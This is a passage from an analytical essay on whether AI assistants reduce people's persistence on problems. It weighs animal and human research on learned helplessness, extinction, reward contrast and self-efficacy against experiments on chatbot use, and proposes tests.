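*Is Learned Helplessness Learned* (2021) argues that the reversal goes too far. Laboratory rats have probably never come to expect control over anything, so they can't show what happens when an animal loses that expectation. People often expect control, and may learn helplessness by losing it, for example by failing one examination after another. The article proposes an experiment in which animals have control for a long time and then lose it. Until someone runs this experiment, the revision is well supported for rats exposed to shock, but much less certain for students who give up on anagrams.

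### Rewards that come regardless of effort

In the 1960s, Maier and Seligman thought of helplessness purely as learning and didn't consider the stress of the shocks important, so they expected uncontrollable rewards to have similar effects. They predicted that "inescapable food" would make animals slower to learn how to get food. This prediction is the part of the theory most relevant to AI help, which brings people successes they haven't worked for.

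In 1972, Engberg and colleagues tested how free food affects later learning in pigeons. One group pressed a pedal for food, another got food whatever it did, and a third had only a little practice with the feeder. All the birds were then shown a disc that lit up from time to time, and food followed each time. Pigeons usually start to peck such a disc, even though they get the food without pecking. The birds that had worked for food started soonest and those that had been given free food started last, which the researchers attributed to "learned laziness".

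Gamzu, Williams and Schwartz objected that this kind of pecking is largely a reflex, set off by a light that signals food, and so is a poor measure of willingness to work. The birds given free food might also have been slow because they had got used to standing by the feeder. As Maier and Seligman recount, Welker answered part of the criticism in 1974 by having pigeons press a pedal for food. Birds that had earlier been given free food were again slower to learn, and the difference was larger when each meal took three presses. Similarly, rats that have been given inescapable shocks have no trouble pressing a lever once to end a shock, but great trouble when it takes three presses.

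Schwartz, Reisberg and Vollmeck (1974), in *Effects Of Treadle Training On Autoshaped Keypecking*, found little difference between groups in how quickly pigeons learned to peck. Later, birds trained on the pedal pecked less than untrained birds, but only when the pedal was still there. Industriousness shouldn't depend on whether a pedal is within reach, so the researchers concluded that the habits were interfering with each other. Eisenberger's yoked rats are also evidence against learned laziness, because they were as willing to press a stiff lever after receiving free food as before.

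Some evidence from people supports the prediction. Tiggemann (1981), in *Noncontingent Success versus Noncontingent Failure and Learned Helplessness*, gave 40 students a task with a buzzer. Some students succeeded and some failed, regardless of what they did. Both experiences made students slower to turn off a buzzer in a later task, and more likely to fail to turn it off. The sound was neutral, so the impairment didn't depend on an unpleasant noise.

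Abramson and colleagues cite four more studies in which uncontrollable good outcomes impaired people, three of them unpublished at the time. They cite an experiment by Benson and Kennelly (1976) as contrary evidence. They also cite a finding that people find it harder to notice a lack of control when they are winning than when they are losing. If so, success that people don't control should make them helpless less readily than failure does.

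In their example, someone who gets $1,000 a month from a trust fund may have trouble adjusting if the money starts to depend on what they do, but the money won't make them sad. Being slow to learn a new way of earning something is also different from being unwilling to try. *A Two-Process Theory of Learned Helplessness* (Koller and Kaplan, 1978), a study of 160 students, argued that motivation and thinking deserve equal weight in any model of helplessness.

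Rewards that come regardless of effort can probably make it harder to learn a new way of earning them, but there is little evidence that they make people give up on tasks they already know how to do. The 2016 revision of the theory weakens the case for that effect further, because free food isn't aversive and so shouldn't produce passivity through the raphe.

### Does AI help resemble uncontrollable events?

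The experiments by Liu and colleagues lacked the classic conditions for helplessness. By Maier and Seligman's definition, people have control whenever their actions change what they get, and participants who asked the assistant for an answer got one. They succeeded often, and the most unpleasant thing they faced was a set of fraction problems. Calling reliance on a chatbot "learned helplessness" therefore stretches the term, because someone who relies on a chatbot is taking an action that gets results.

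There is a narrower version of the analogy that deserves more attention. People with an assistant still control whether they get the right answer, but their own reasoning may no longer affect it. With invented numbers:

| Situation | Chance of a right answer after thinking | Chance without thinking | Contingency on thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant available, and the person always asks it | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
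| Assistant gone | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

Someone who spends ten minutes in the first situation might come to expect that thinking makes no difference and carry this expectation into the second, where they would skip problems they could have solved. This could happen with fractions or reading, and it should mainly affect people who ask for complete answers, since those who ask for hints still have to think. Both predictions agree with Liu's results, but they also follow from other explanations.

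The main weakness of this argument is that people who ask for the answer straight away never find out whether thinking would have worked. The students who became helpless in Hiroto and Seligman's experiments had tried to stop the noise and failed, while those who had only listened to it did better afterwards. A participant who types "answer?" twelve times seems more like the listeners. The analogy with learned helplessness fits better if people think first and then find that the assistant would have given them the same answer anyway.

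Past experience should also protect adults, who have been solving problems by thinking for most of their lives. Ten escape trials were enough to immunize dogs against helplessness. In Liu's second experiment, everyone did three easy problems alone before the assistant appeared, which could have immunized them slightly. The loss was smaller than in the first experiment, but the first experiment's flawed exclusions more likely explain the difference.

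Participants could also see that the situation had changed, because the chat window had closed. Abramson's theory predicts that helplessness will spread to a new situation only if people blame something still present in it. If they think the assistant was doing the work, that cause disappears with the assistant. The belief "I can't do this without help" still applies after the assistant is gone, but it is about one's own ability, and people can hold it while still thinking that reasoning works for others.

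The small average effect in Liu's experiments isn't strong evidence against helplessness, because some of the dogs gave up while others behaved normally. Skip rates in the first experiment show a similar split. The AI group skipped 20% of the test problems, and individual skip rates had a standard deviation of 36 percentage points. The standard deviation would have been about 23 points if everyone had been equally likely to skip each problem, and 40 if a fifth of them had skipped all three problems and the others none. Most of the skipping must therefore have come from a minority who skipped most or all of the test. But the unaided group was similarly divided, with a standard deviation of 28 points (against 18 and 31 on the same two assumptions), so AI help didn't create the split. Some of the people who skipped may have been unable to do the problems.

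Under the 2016 revision, another possibility is that people who worked alone learned that they could master something mildly unpleasant, and people with the assistant did not. Liu's study had no untrained group, which would have helped to test this explanation. In the dog experiments, animals that had controlled the shocks did about as well afterwards as animals that had never been shocked. If people are similar, practising alone shouldn't make them more persistent than no practice at all, and the revision doesn't explain why pleasant, successful practice with an assistant should make them less persistent.

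A direct test would start by measuring whether people believe that thinking improves their results. Before and after using an assistant, participants could estimate their chance of getting a problem right if they think it through and if they don't. If the assistant causes helplessness, the two estimates must move closer together. If AI users skip more problems but still believe that thinking would help, something other than helplessness is making them skip.

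The test also needs a yoked group. Some participants would solve problems by their own reasoning, while their yoked partners worked just as long on similar problems and were told they were right equally often, whatever they answered. A third group would use an ordinary assistant, and a fourth would have no practice. Another experimenter would then give everyone a different kind of task, such as anagrams with a hidden pattern. If AI help causes helplessness, its users should resemble the yoked group, giving up more often and needing more correct answers in a row before they notice the pattern. A dislike of effort would explain the giving up, but not why people who had kept trying were slow to learn from their own success.

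## What happens when an easy reward stops

In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, people with an assistant could get a right answer whenever they asked, until the chat window closed. Animal research has examined similar changes. A behaviour that has been rewarded every time usually dies out sooner once the rewards end than one that has been rewarded only sometimes. Animals that go from a large reward to a small one may also work less for the small one than animals that never had anything better.

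### Rewarded every time or one time in five

Suppose two rats each press a lever 100 times. The first gets a food pellet for every press. The second has a one-in-five chance of a pellet each time and ends up with about 20. Then the food stops for both. The first rat will probably give up sooner, even though it has earned about five times as much food. Psychologists call this the *partial reinforcement extinction effect*.

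Clark Hull's 1943 theory couldn't explain why animals rewarded only some of the time persist longer once the rewards stop. Hull held that each reward strengthens a habit and that stronger habits take longer to extinguish. But as Capaldi (1994) points out in *The sequential view*, if two animals have the same number of trials, the one that gets fewer rewards can't have the stronger habit.

The simplest explanation is that a change is easier to notice after constant reward. The textbook chapter *Resistance to Extinction* attributes this idea to Mowrer and Jones. A single press without food is new to the first rat, but the second rat has often pressed and got nothing. While the food was still coming, the second rat's chance of five unrewarded presses in a row was 0.8⁵, or 33%, and its chance of ten was 11%. The chance falls below 5% only at 14 presses, so this rat has good reason to keep pressing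 for a while.

Noticing that the reward has stopped can't be the whole explanation, because persistence also carries over to tasks where the change is equally obvious to everyone. Nation, Cooney and Gartrell showed this with college students in 1979, in an experiment that Eisenberger describes. The students moved a peg, and some were rewarded on every trial and others on half the trials. After those rewards stopped, all the students earned a reward for every press of a button, until that reward stopped too. The students who had been rewarded only half the time in the peg task then kept pressing the button more than the others did, so they must have learned something from that task that made them keep going.

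*The Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect Depends on Learning About Nonreinforced Trials* (2019) reports an experiment with rats which suggests that the effect comes from what animals learn on unrewarded trials, not from the lower chance of reward on each trial. The two classic theories disagree about what the animals learn on those trials.

### Frustration and memory

Amsel (1994), in *Precis of Frustration Theory*, defines frustration as the temporary state that follows when an animal expects a reward and doesn't get one. He explains the effect in four stages:

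1. A rat finds food at the end of a runway and comes to expect it there.
2. On some runs there is no food, which frustrates the rat. After a while, the runway itself makes the rat anticipate frustration.
3. This unpleasant anticipation conflicts with the urge to run, so the rat's running becomes erratic.
4. The rat keeps running anyway and sometimes finds food. Since it has now earned food while anticipating frustration, the feeling becomes a signal to carry on.

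When the food stops for good, a rat that was rewarded only some of the time has already learned to run while frustrated. A rat that has always found food hasn't learned this, so frustration disrupts its running. Amsel's theory also explains why, after constant reward, animals stop sooner if the rewards were large. But Amsel allows that, with intermittent reward, some animals remain stuck in the conflict of the third stage, and others learn to stay away and so give up faster.

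In Capaldi's theory, the signal is a memory. At the start of a run, a rat remembers how the last few runs ended. If it has found food after four empty runs, the memory of four empty runs becomes a cue to run again. A rat that has always found food has never been rewarded while remembering empty runs, so when the food stops, that memory is not a cue to run and the rat slows down.

Capaldi's best evidence comes from rats that found food on every other run. They learned to run fast when food was due and slowly when it wasn't, although the runway contained no cue to whether food was there. They could do this even with a day between runs. Some laboratories at first failed to repeat the result at such long intervals, but later experimenters succeeded by making the previous outcome easier to remember.

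Each theory explains findings that the other doesn't. Frustration theory explains why rats on intermittent reward run faster than other rats at the start of a runway but slower near the end. Capaldi concedes that his own theory doesn't explain this, but it does explain why the order of rewarded and unrewarded runs matters. He wrote in 1994 that no available theory explained all the data.

In Liu's experiments, the AI group resembles the rats that got constant reward. The unaided group resembles the rats that got intermittent reward, because it got some problems wrong and later ones right. Under either theory, the unaided group should have learned to keep going after a failure, while people who copied every answer had no failures to learn from. The gap between the groups would then come from persistence that the unaided group gained. Liu's study can't rule this out because it had no untrained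 group.

The comparison with extinction is flawed. Solving a fraction problem still produced a right answer after the assistant was removed, so thinking was still rewarded. Asking was no longer rewarded, but it was also no longer possible, because the chat window was closed. To study extinction in the strict sense, researchers would have to leave the window open, have the assistant stop answering, and count how often people kept asking.

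### From a better reward to a worse one

In 1928 Elliott trained rats to run through a maze for bran mash, then switched them to sunflower seeds, which they liked less. According to *Behavioural responses to unexpected changes in reward quality*, these rats ended up running more slowly than rats that had always received seeds. Crespi found the same in 1942 when he reduced the amount of food at the end of a runway. This drop below the level of animals that never had the better reward is called *successive negative contrast*. The comparison group is needed because a rat might run more slowly for a smaller meal even if it had never had a larger one.

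*A Within-trial Contrast Effect and its Implications for Several Social Psychological Phenomena* (Zentall, 2005) describes an early example with monkeys. They would normally work for lettuce, but after a period of getting fruit, they often refused to eat the lettuce.

The psychologist Charles Flaherty reviewed this research in 1982 and again in a book in 1996. By then many experiments measured drinking instead of running. *Are mice a bad model for successive negative contrast?* describes the standard procedure. Rats can drink a 32% sugar solution for five minutes a day for ten days, then a 4% solution for five more days. The experimenters compare them with rats that have had the 4% solution throughout.

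The effect can be large, but it often fades quickly. In *Hypoalgesia Induced by Reward Devaluation in Rats*, rats drank less than the comparison group on the first day after the switch (a d of roughly 0.7, estimated from the test statistics), but not reliably less on the next two days. *Negative mood affects the expression of negative but not positive emotions in mice* measured how many times a mouse licked before pausing, a sign of how much it likes the drink. The effect started at a d between about 1 and 1.5, but by the second test period it remained only in mice that handlers picked up by the tail, which is more stressful than being carried in a tunnel.

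*Contexts Control Negative Contrast and Restrict the Expression of Flavor Preference Conditioning* reports an even briefer effect. Eight rats drank the weak solution in two places, one where they used to get the strong solution and one where they had always had the weak one. Their bursts of licking were shorter where they used to get the strong solution, but only for about two minutes, and they drank as much there as in the other place. If contrast works the same way in people, they should be most inclined to skip problems in the place or program where they used to have help.

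Contrast appears less reliably in effort than in drinking. Rats that drink less of a weak sugar solution after a strong one often don't run to it any more slowly, although rats do slow down when switched to less food. Contrast and the partial reinforcement effect may depend on somewhat different processes. Amsel reports that rat pups show the partial reinforcement effect at about two weeks old but negative contrast only at about 25 days.

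The usual explanation of contrast is that an animal expecting a large reward becomes frustrated when it finds a small one, and the frustration interferes with its running. Capaldi proposed instead that any change in the conditions of training disrupts behaviour. Zentall gives two reasons to doubt this. Contrast still occurs when experimenters switch animals back and forth between large and small rewards, so it doesn't require a new situation. And animals that go from a small reward to a large one sometimes run faster than animals that always had the large one, whereas a disruption should slow them down.

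There is less evidence about people, and much of it concerns feelings. *Reward and punisher experience alter rodent decision-making in a judgement bias task* cites research in which people's reported mood depended on how their earnings compared with what they expected, not on the amount. The boredom that Wu and colleagues found when people returned to working alone might be another example. Zentall's *Animals Prefer Reinforcement that Follows Greater Effort* reports a related effect in children and adults, who valued rewards more when they had worked harder for them. None of these results shows that people work less after losing a better reward.

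Liu's experiments have the same form as Crespi's. The AI group succeeded easily at first, then had to work for success, and did worse than a group that had needed to work for it from the start. But Crespi's rats had all practised running, while many in the AI group had done little work on fractions.

It is also unclear what reward became smaller. The pay stayed the same and people could still get answers right, but they got fewer right per minute. Suppose a problem takes 20 seconds with the assistant and two minutes without it. The rate of right answers then drops from three a minute to one every two minutes, a sixth of what it was. If people judge the reward by this rate, contrast would lower V, the value of success in the inequality for trying or skipping.

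### A new sense of how long a task should take

Liu and colleagues' own first explanation concerns C, the felt cost of effort. People have a reference point for how long a task should take, and an assistant that finishes it in seconds lowers that reference point. Ordinary work then feels slow and more tiring. They compare this with *hedonic adaptation*, in which people get used to better circumstances and enjoy them less. Each request for an answer lowers the reference point further, which makes unaided work feel harder and the next request more attractive.

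Liu and colleagues give no formula, but a simple one helps to show what the idea implies. Suppose that after each problem a person's reference point moves 30% of the way towards the time that problem took:

new reference = old reference + 0.3 × (time taken − old reference)

Someone who expects a problem to take 60 seconds does five problems with an assistant, at 10 seconds each. Their reference point falls to 45 seconds after the first problem and to 18 after the fifth. Then the assistant disappears, and each problem takes 60 seconds again:

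| Problem after the assistant is gone | Reference point (seconds) | Extra time compared with the reference (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 18 | 42 |
| 2nd | 31 | 29 |
| 3rd | 40 | 20 |
| 6th | 53 | 7 |
| 10th | 58 | 2 |

These numbers are invented for illustration. If five problems are enough to shift the reference point, about as many should shift it most of the way back. A loss of persistence that appears this fast and then lasts for weeks would need another explanation.

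People who attempt the first few problems should recover, but those who skip them may not, because a skipped problem takes only a few seconds. Someone who skips doesn't relearn how long the work takes, so the reference point stays low or falls further.

One objection is that people can keep separate standards for different ways of doing a task. A commuter who usually drives to work doesn't expect to walk there in the same time. Adults know that chatbots are fast, so they may not expect to match that speed. Liu and colleagues did not measure how long participants thought a problem should take or how tiring it felt, and the effort ratings in Maier's experiment showed no clear sign of a shift. But at least one student in Tran's interviews judged coding time against an AI's speed.

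The reference-point explanation and contrast both depend on a comparison with the recent past. Contrast makes a right answer seem worth less, whereas a shifted reference point makes the work feel longer without changing what the answer is worth. Contrast should therefore make people less willing to do any problem, while a shifted reference point should mainly put them off long ones. With a shifted reference point, a fraction problem that takes 15 seconds would still feel normal to the person in the table.

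Learned industriousness and a shifted reference point could both explain why people give up sooner after AI help, but only learned industriousness requires conditioning, in which rewards repeatedly follow easy work. A reference point could shift just because people compare their own pace with the chatbot's. If people gave up sooner on their own after only watching a recording of a chatbot solving problems in seconds, comparison would be the better explanation. An assistant that gave complete answers slowly would test the opposite case, because it would still reward low effort without making problems seem quick to solve.

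### Predictions for a longer test

All these explanations predict a gap between the groups as soon as the assistant is removed, and Liu and colleagues found one. However, according to Amsel's frustration theory, frustration first causes a brief burst of energy, so some people might try harder on the first unaided problem before they start skipping problems.

If contrast or a shifted reference point causes the gap between the groups, the gap should close as people do more problems alone. It should last longer if the unaided group has learned persistence from intermittent success. Eisenberger describes an experiment in which rats had pressed a lever either once or 15 times for each meal. The rats that had pressed 15 times ran faster in a runway after the food there stopped, and they still did so after the experimenters restored the food and stopped it again.

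Help on only some of the problems should do less harm than help on all of them. Under the formula above, someone who alternates between aided and unaided problems ends up with a reference point between 31 and 39 seconds, so a 60-second problem exceeds it by 21 to 29 seconds instead of 42. Frustration theory also predicts less harm, because people who repeatedly have to manage alone, and often succeed, learn to work through the irritation. But intermittent help could also make people slower to stop asking, because asking is rewarded only some of the time, as the second rat's lever presses were.

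Announcing that the help is about to end should reduce frustration, because frustration depends on expecting a reward. It might not remove contrast, which occurs even in animals that have been through the same switch before. It should also have little effect on a shifted reference point, because knowing that the help will end doesn't change how long the last few problems took.

Liu's three-problem tests can show the immediate gap between the groups but not whether it closes. The problems came in a fixed order, and in both fraction experiments the last was the easiest, 3/4 ÷ 1/2. If the groups skipped that problem equally often, the AI group might have recovered, or the problem might have been too easy to skip. In the reading test, the AI group had only about six extra skips per question, too few to reveal a trend.

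A test of perhaps twenty problems in random order would be much more informative. It would have to include problems that everyone could already solve, because people also get better at fractions with practice, and that alone could close a gap in solving.

The experiments also can't show the effect of intermittent help or of clear notice that help will end, because the AI group had the assistant for every practice problem and didn't know when they would lose it. The advance notice may help explain the smaller loss in Maier's experiment, but so may the smaller number of complete answers.

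### Repeated responses and deliberate choices

It isn't obvious that the same laws apply to a rat that presses a lever hundreds of times and a person who reads a fraction problem and decides to skip it. Amsel's own description of his theory supports this objection. He says it concerns learning that takes many trials and involves little or no awareness, whereas Liu's participants had the assistant for a dozen problems at most. They also saw the chat window close, so they didn't have to work out from a run of failures that conditions had changed. The simplest explanation of the partial reinforcement effect therefore can't account for Liu's result.

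The effect occurs when people make choices, but it seems to be modest. *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis* (2013) reports that people were more likely to keep choosing an option after its rewards stopped if it had rewarded them only some of the time. But while the rewards lasted, intermittent rewards had a much larger effect in the opposite direction, making people less likely to choose the option. Outside the laboratory, Yukl and colleagues found that tree planters were less productive when their rewards were intermittent, even when they earned more on average.

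Rats behave less mechanically than the objection assumes. Capaldi cites evidence that they count rewards and anticipate the next ones. People's deliberate choices also depend on feelings whose causes they may not know. Kool's participants, for example, avoided the harder deck of cards without noticing that it was harder. Someone can consciously decide that two minutes is too long to spend on a fraction problem without realizing that the last ten minutes have changed what seems long to them.

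The objection therefore weakens the theories of extinction more than it weakens contrast or the reference-point explanation, which both concern the values people weigh when they choose. Researchers could test the reference-point explanation by telling half the participants, just before the unaided problems, that most people need about a minute for each. If AI users skip problems because their sense of time is distorted, this information should reduce their skipping more than it reduces skipping among people who worked alone.

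## What being helped tells people about their ability

A person who has just lost an assistant may skip a problem because they doubt they can solve it. This doubt lowers p, the chance of success they expect when deciding whether to try, even if effort feels no worse than before. *Self-efficacy* is a person's belief that they can succeed at a given task. The psychologist Albert Bandura built a theory of behaviour around it in his 1977 article *Self-efficacy* and distinguished it from the belief that success will pay off. A student may be sure that finishing every exercise would earn her a good grade, but not start because she doubts she could finish them.

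Bandura thought people judge their ability from their own successes and failures, from what they see others manage, from what others tell them, and from bodily signs such as a racing heart. He considered people's own successes the most convincing evidence, but they gain less confidence from a success they credit to outside help than from one they credit to their own skill. Therapists using his methods to treat fear of snakes might at first hold the snake with the patient or provide gloves. They then withdrew this help so that patients could find out what they could do without it.

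### What twelve copied answers reveal

A simple formula called the rule of succession estimates someone's chance of solving the next problem from the problems they have already tried alone:

(right answers + 1) / (attempts + 2)

It assumes that the problems are equally hard and that, before the first attempt, the person considers every chance from 0 to 100% equally likely. Three people who have each finished twelve problems would then estimate their chances on the thirteenth as follows:

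| First twelve problems | Attempts alone | Right alone | Estimated chance on the thirteenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved all twelve alone | 12 | 12 | 93% |
| Solved nine of twelve alone | 12 | 9 | 71% |
| Copied twelve answers | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The person who copied knows as little about their ability as they did at the start, so they haven't learned that they are bad at these problems. The person who solved all twelve can be 95% sure that their real chance of solving one is above 79%, while the person who copied can be 95% sure only that it is above 5%. With the invented values used earlier, an attempt is worthwhile only if this chance, p, is above 0.6, so the first two people would try the thirteenth problem and the third would skip it.

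Having an AI assistant available does not by itself stop people from learning about their own ability. Someone who works out each answer before looking at the assistant's answer learns as much about their ability as someone who works alone and then checks.

Liu and colleagues' second explanation for the loss of persistence is that people learn what they can do by struggling with problems, and an assistant takes away the struggle. This would harm their *metacognitive calibration*, the match between how well people expect to do and how well they actually do. The explanation is a conjecture, because Liu and colleagues did not ask participants how confident they were.

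This explanation also has a gap. Copying answers leaves confidence unchanged, so it makes people less persistent than those who work alone only if working alone raises confidence, which depends on how confident they were at the start. By the formula, someone who solved all three pretest problems in Experiment 2 would estimate their chance of success at 80%, and copying eleven answers would not change that. Someone who also solved all three, then got eight of the next eleven right alone, would estimate 12/16, or 75%. The second person would know their own ability better but be slightly less confident.

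Easy problems are a poor guide to hard ones, so real estimates would not follow the formula this closely. But accurate self-knowledge can lower confidence as well as raise it. Liu's explanation works only if most people in the AI group would have underestimated themselves. That is plausible for adults who haven't added fractions since school, but nobody has checked.

Over a longer period, help on demand could produce such a bias, because people who overestimate their ability try problems alone and soon find out that they were wrong, while people who underestimate it ask for help and never find out. The bias would take longer than a dozen fraction problems to develop, because it depends on people repeatedly choosing between trying a problem and asking for help.

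### When help makes people worse

Confidence could also fall below its starting level if people take the help itself as a sign that they need it. Langer and Benevento found something similar in *Self-Induced Dependence* (1978), although nobody in their experiments received answers. People first did well on a task alone, then worked in pairs on a different task, some with the title of "boss" and others "assistant". When they returned to the first task, the former assistants did only about half as well as they had originally. They had lost no skill and had practiced as much as the bosses, so the inferior role alone had apparently made them doubt an ability they had just demonstrated.

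Avorn and Langer tested actual help in *Induced Disability in Nursing Home Patients* (1982), a randomized trial with 72 residents whose average age was 78. Over several sessions, staff helped some residents place the pieces of a simple jigsaw puzzle and gave others only encouragement. The residents who were helped then did worse than they had at the start, while those who were encouraged improved. A decline from people's own starting level is stronger evidence of harm than a gap between groups, which might appear only because the other group improved.

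In *Children Persist Less When Adults Take Over* (2021), Leonard and colleagues first observed 34 families and found that parents who took over more often on a hard puzzle tended to have less persistent children. Parents may have stepped in because their children gave up easily, so the researchers also ran an experiment with 150 four- and five-year-olds. Children gave up sooner on a later task if an adult had taken over a hard puzzle and finished it than if the adult had left them to work on it themselves.

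Doubt about their ability is only one possible reason. The children may have expected the adult to step in again, in which case it made sense to stop and wait. The residents, too, may have learned to leave the puzzle to the staff.

In all these experiments, another person implied a judgement of someone's ability by giving them a lesser role or taking over without being asked. A chatbot that answers on request implies much less. Liu's participants also knew that the researchers had assigned them to the AI group, so having an assistant did not reflect on their ability. The older experiments make it plausible that help can reduce persistence within a single session, but that effect may depend on people taking the help as a judgement of their ability, which Liu's participants had little reason to do.

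To test whether people take help as a sign of low ability, researchers could give everyone the same assistant. They could tell some people that a computer had assigned it at random, and others that it was for people who had done poorly on the pretest. If people do take help as a sign of low ability, the second group should skip more problems once the assistant is gone. The researchers would have to correct the false explanation afterwards.

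### Searching for easy answers

A similar question came up with search engines before chatbots. Storm, Stone and Benjamin (2017) had some people answer hard trivia questions from memory and others answer them with Google. Everyone then got easier questions and could choose whether to use Google. One hard question was who was king of England during the American Revolution, and one easy question was what a baby goat is called (UC Santa Cruz, *Study finds that the more you Google, the more likely you are*, 2016). Those who had used Google for the hard questions were more likely to use it for the easy ones too.

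They also spent less time trying to remember before they turned to Google. According to Cision's *How the Internet is increasingly taking over human memory*, a press release for the article, 30% of them did not try to answer even one easy question from memory. The effect persisted even when they had to get off a sofa and use an old, slow iPod to search, so convenience can't be the whole reason. Searching was also reasonable, because people answered more accurately when they searched.

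This resembles what happened with AI assistants, except that Google remained available. The experiments measured how readily people went back to a tool, whereas Liu measured whether they kept trying once it was gone. Someone who searches for the name of a baby goat might try hard to remember it without a phone.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2017) report in *Short-term Internet search using makes people rely on search engines* that people relied more on searching after six days of training. They compared 31 people with their own earlier results, which provides weaker evidence than a randomized comparison would.

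Later work by Bittner and Storm is more relevant because it tested whether losing confidence in their memory makes people search more. *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments* (2021) again found that searching led to more searching, but found no conclusive evidence that it changed how people judged their own knowledge. *Investigating the Metacognitive Mechanisms Underlying the Internet Fixation Effect* (2022) summarized four experiments that looked for signs that people underrated their memory, and found no evidence that such underconfidence drives the effect. Their journal article, *Online searching can lead to internet fixation without reducing metacognitive confidence* (2026), also reports four experiments, possibly the same ones, and its title states the conclusion.

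This is the closest thing to a direct test of the self-knowledge explanation, and the results count against it. People came to rely on a tool more without thinking less of their own ability. A habit of searching or a preference for the quicker method would be enough to explain this.

The result may not carry over to fractions. People usually know within a second or two whether they can remember a fact, so they have good evidence about their memory even when they decide to search. It is harder for them to judge whether they can solve a three-step fraction problem before they start it. Doubt about their ability could therefore matter more in Liu's task than in trivia.

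Other experiments suggest that searching can even make people overconfident. PsyPost's *searching the internet inflates estimates of internal knowledge* reports that people who had searched online for explanations later rated themselves better able to explain unrelated topics than people who had not been allowed to search. When the researchers repeated the experiment, giving some people a text and having others find the same text online, only those who searched rated themselves higher, according to the British Psychological Society. People seem to have mistaken easy access to information for their own knowledge. A chatbot makes access even easier, so it might raise confidence in the same way.

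### Which comes first, doubt or AI use

Low confidence may cause AI use rather than result from it. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, 2026) studied 153 students in a university course on mathematical proof. After the first midterm, students rated four statements, such as "I expect to do very well in this class", from 1 to 7, and the average was their self-efficacy score. The researchers then gave about half of the students, chosen at random, access to an AI chatbot and a separate tool that commented on students' proofs. The others got access to both after the second midterm.

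While only one group had access to AI, it scored 2.6 points higher on homework than the other group, after adjustment for earlier homework scores. On the second midterm, which everyone took without AI, the group with earlier access scored about 2.5 points lower after a similar adjustment, but this difference could be due to chance.

Once everyone had access, the less confident students used the chatbot more. Among students with the same score on the second midterm, those one point higher in self-efficacy sent 39% fewer messages and made 31% fewer requests for comments on their proofs. Chen and colleagues measured self-efficacy before giving anyone access, so their chatbot could not have caused these differences in confidence. However, students could use other AI tools outside exams, which may already have raised or lowered their confidence.

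Students who sent the chatbot more messages later scored lower on the third midterm, by about 3 points for each additional 100 messages, even after controlling for self-efficacy and the previous exam score. Requesting feedback on written proofs was not associated with lower scores. Students had to attempt a proof before using the feedback tool, whereas they could press the chatbot for the next step. The chatbot was instructed to give hints, but it supplied a step of the proof when one student wrote "I don't know, tell me".

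Chen and colleagues calculate how much of the link between students' confidence in their ability (self-efficacy) and their exam scores was explained by chatbot use. A student one point lower in self-efficacy sent about 21 more messages, and each message was associated with about 0.03 fewer exam points, for a difference of 0.62 points. Across all the paths in their model, the same gap in self-efficacy was associated with a difference of about 6.6 points on the third midterm, so roughly nine-tenths of the difference had other sources. Some of the more confident students were probably better at proofs and knew it.

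Even the 0.62 points may not be an effect of the chatbot, because students chose how much to use it. A student who was struggling to follow the last part of the course would have had reason to send many messages and to expect a poor result. The score on one earlier exam doesn't fully account for such differences.

The researchers also measured self-efficacy only once, so their study can't show whether using the chatbot changed it. In an interview, one student said that finishing a problem with the system's help made them more confident that their solution was correct, but "not entirely" more confident about new problems. Bandura would have expected this after a success that was partly due to help.

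Reverse causation can't explain the overall gap in Liu's experiments, because assistants were assigned at random. But it could explain why people who asked for direct answers did worst. Liu and colleagues infer from similar pretest results that everyone began with similar skill and motivation. But the pretest had three easy problems, and people with the same score can differ greatly in confidence. The less confident may have asked for more answers, as they did in Maier's experiment.

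Self-doubt and AI use could also reinforce each other. A student who doubts her ability asks for the answer, gets no evidence about whether she could have solved the problem herself, and so has the same doubts about the next one. There is some evidence that doubt leads people to ask, but much less that asking maintains or deepens the doubt. No study seems to have tracked both effects in the same people over time.

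### Confident users who give up

Much of the evidence on AI use, however, links it to greater confidence. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, cite a study in which frequent AI use made university students feel more confident and efficient, but also more dependent on the technology. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (2026), Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use ChatGPT on 20 logic problems from the admission test for American law schools. The participants scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population that had worked without AI, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

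Liu's results conflict with the self-knowledge explanation. If using AI makes people overrate their ability, they should expect to solve the next problem and be more willing to try it, but Liu's AI group skipped more problems, or at least no fewer.

The findings may conflict partly because researchers ask about different things. The participants in Fernandes's experiment estimated how well they had done with ChatGPT, not how well they would do without it. A student might reasonably think she has a 90% chance of solving a problem with an assistant but only a 40% chance alone. Some of the students Tran interviewed described a similar difference in confidence. Even Chen's statements about doing well "in this class" don't separate the two kinds of confidence, since a course grade includes homework that students can do with help.

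Alternatively, people may start the unaided problems with too much confidence and lose it abruptly when they get stuck. The AI group should then skip few of the first problems after the assistant is removed and more of the later ones. The difference in skipping between the groups would widen over the first few problems, whereas it should shrink if the cause is a fading reference point.

Overconfidence might also make people careless. Someone who thinks fractions are easy may type the first answer that comes to mind, which would lower the solve rate without raising the skip rate. This explanation fits Experiment 2 better than Experiment 3. In Experiment 2, about half of the 6-point gap in the solve rate came from extra wrong answers and the rest from extra skips.

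Researchers could test whether doubt about ability causes the skipping by asking participants how many of the next three problems they expect to solve alone, and how many with the assistant. They would ask before practice, just before removing the assistant, and again afterwards. If doubt is the cause, the AI group's estimates for working alone should be lower than the unaided group's after practice, and people with the same estimate should skip equally often in both groups. Comparing the estimates with actual scores would show who was overconfident. Because the questions might make people think harder about their ability, researchers should ask only half of each group.

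Low estimates could still result from some other problem, such as real loss of skill, so a better test would change the estimates directly. After removing the assistant, the researchers could give half the participants an accurate forecast, for example that people with their pretest score usually solve three out of four such problems alone. If AI users skip problems because they underrate themselves, the forecast should reduce their skipping more than it does for people who have just spent ten minutes working without AI and seen how well they do. If AI users are overconfident, the forecast should do little to keep them working and might even make some of them skip more.

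## Lost practice and test conditions as rival explanations

Someone who skips a fraction problem after losing an AI assistant may be worse at fractions than someone who has just done a dozen such problems alone. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the unaided group practised while many people in the AI group copied answers. If copying left them less able, their real chance of success, p, was lower, and it was sensible to skip problems they would probably have got wrong, even if their attitude to effort had not changed.

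This explanation also predicts that AI users will make more mistakes on the problems they do try, which giving up can't explain by itself.

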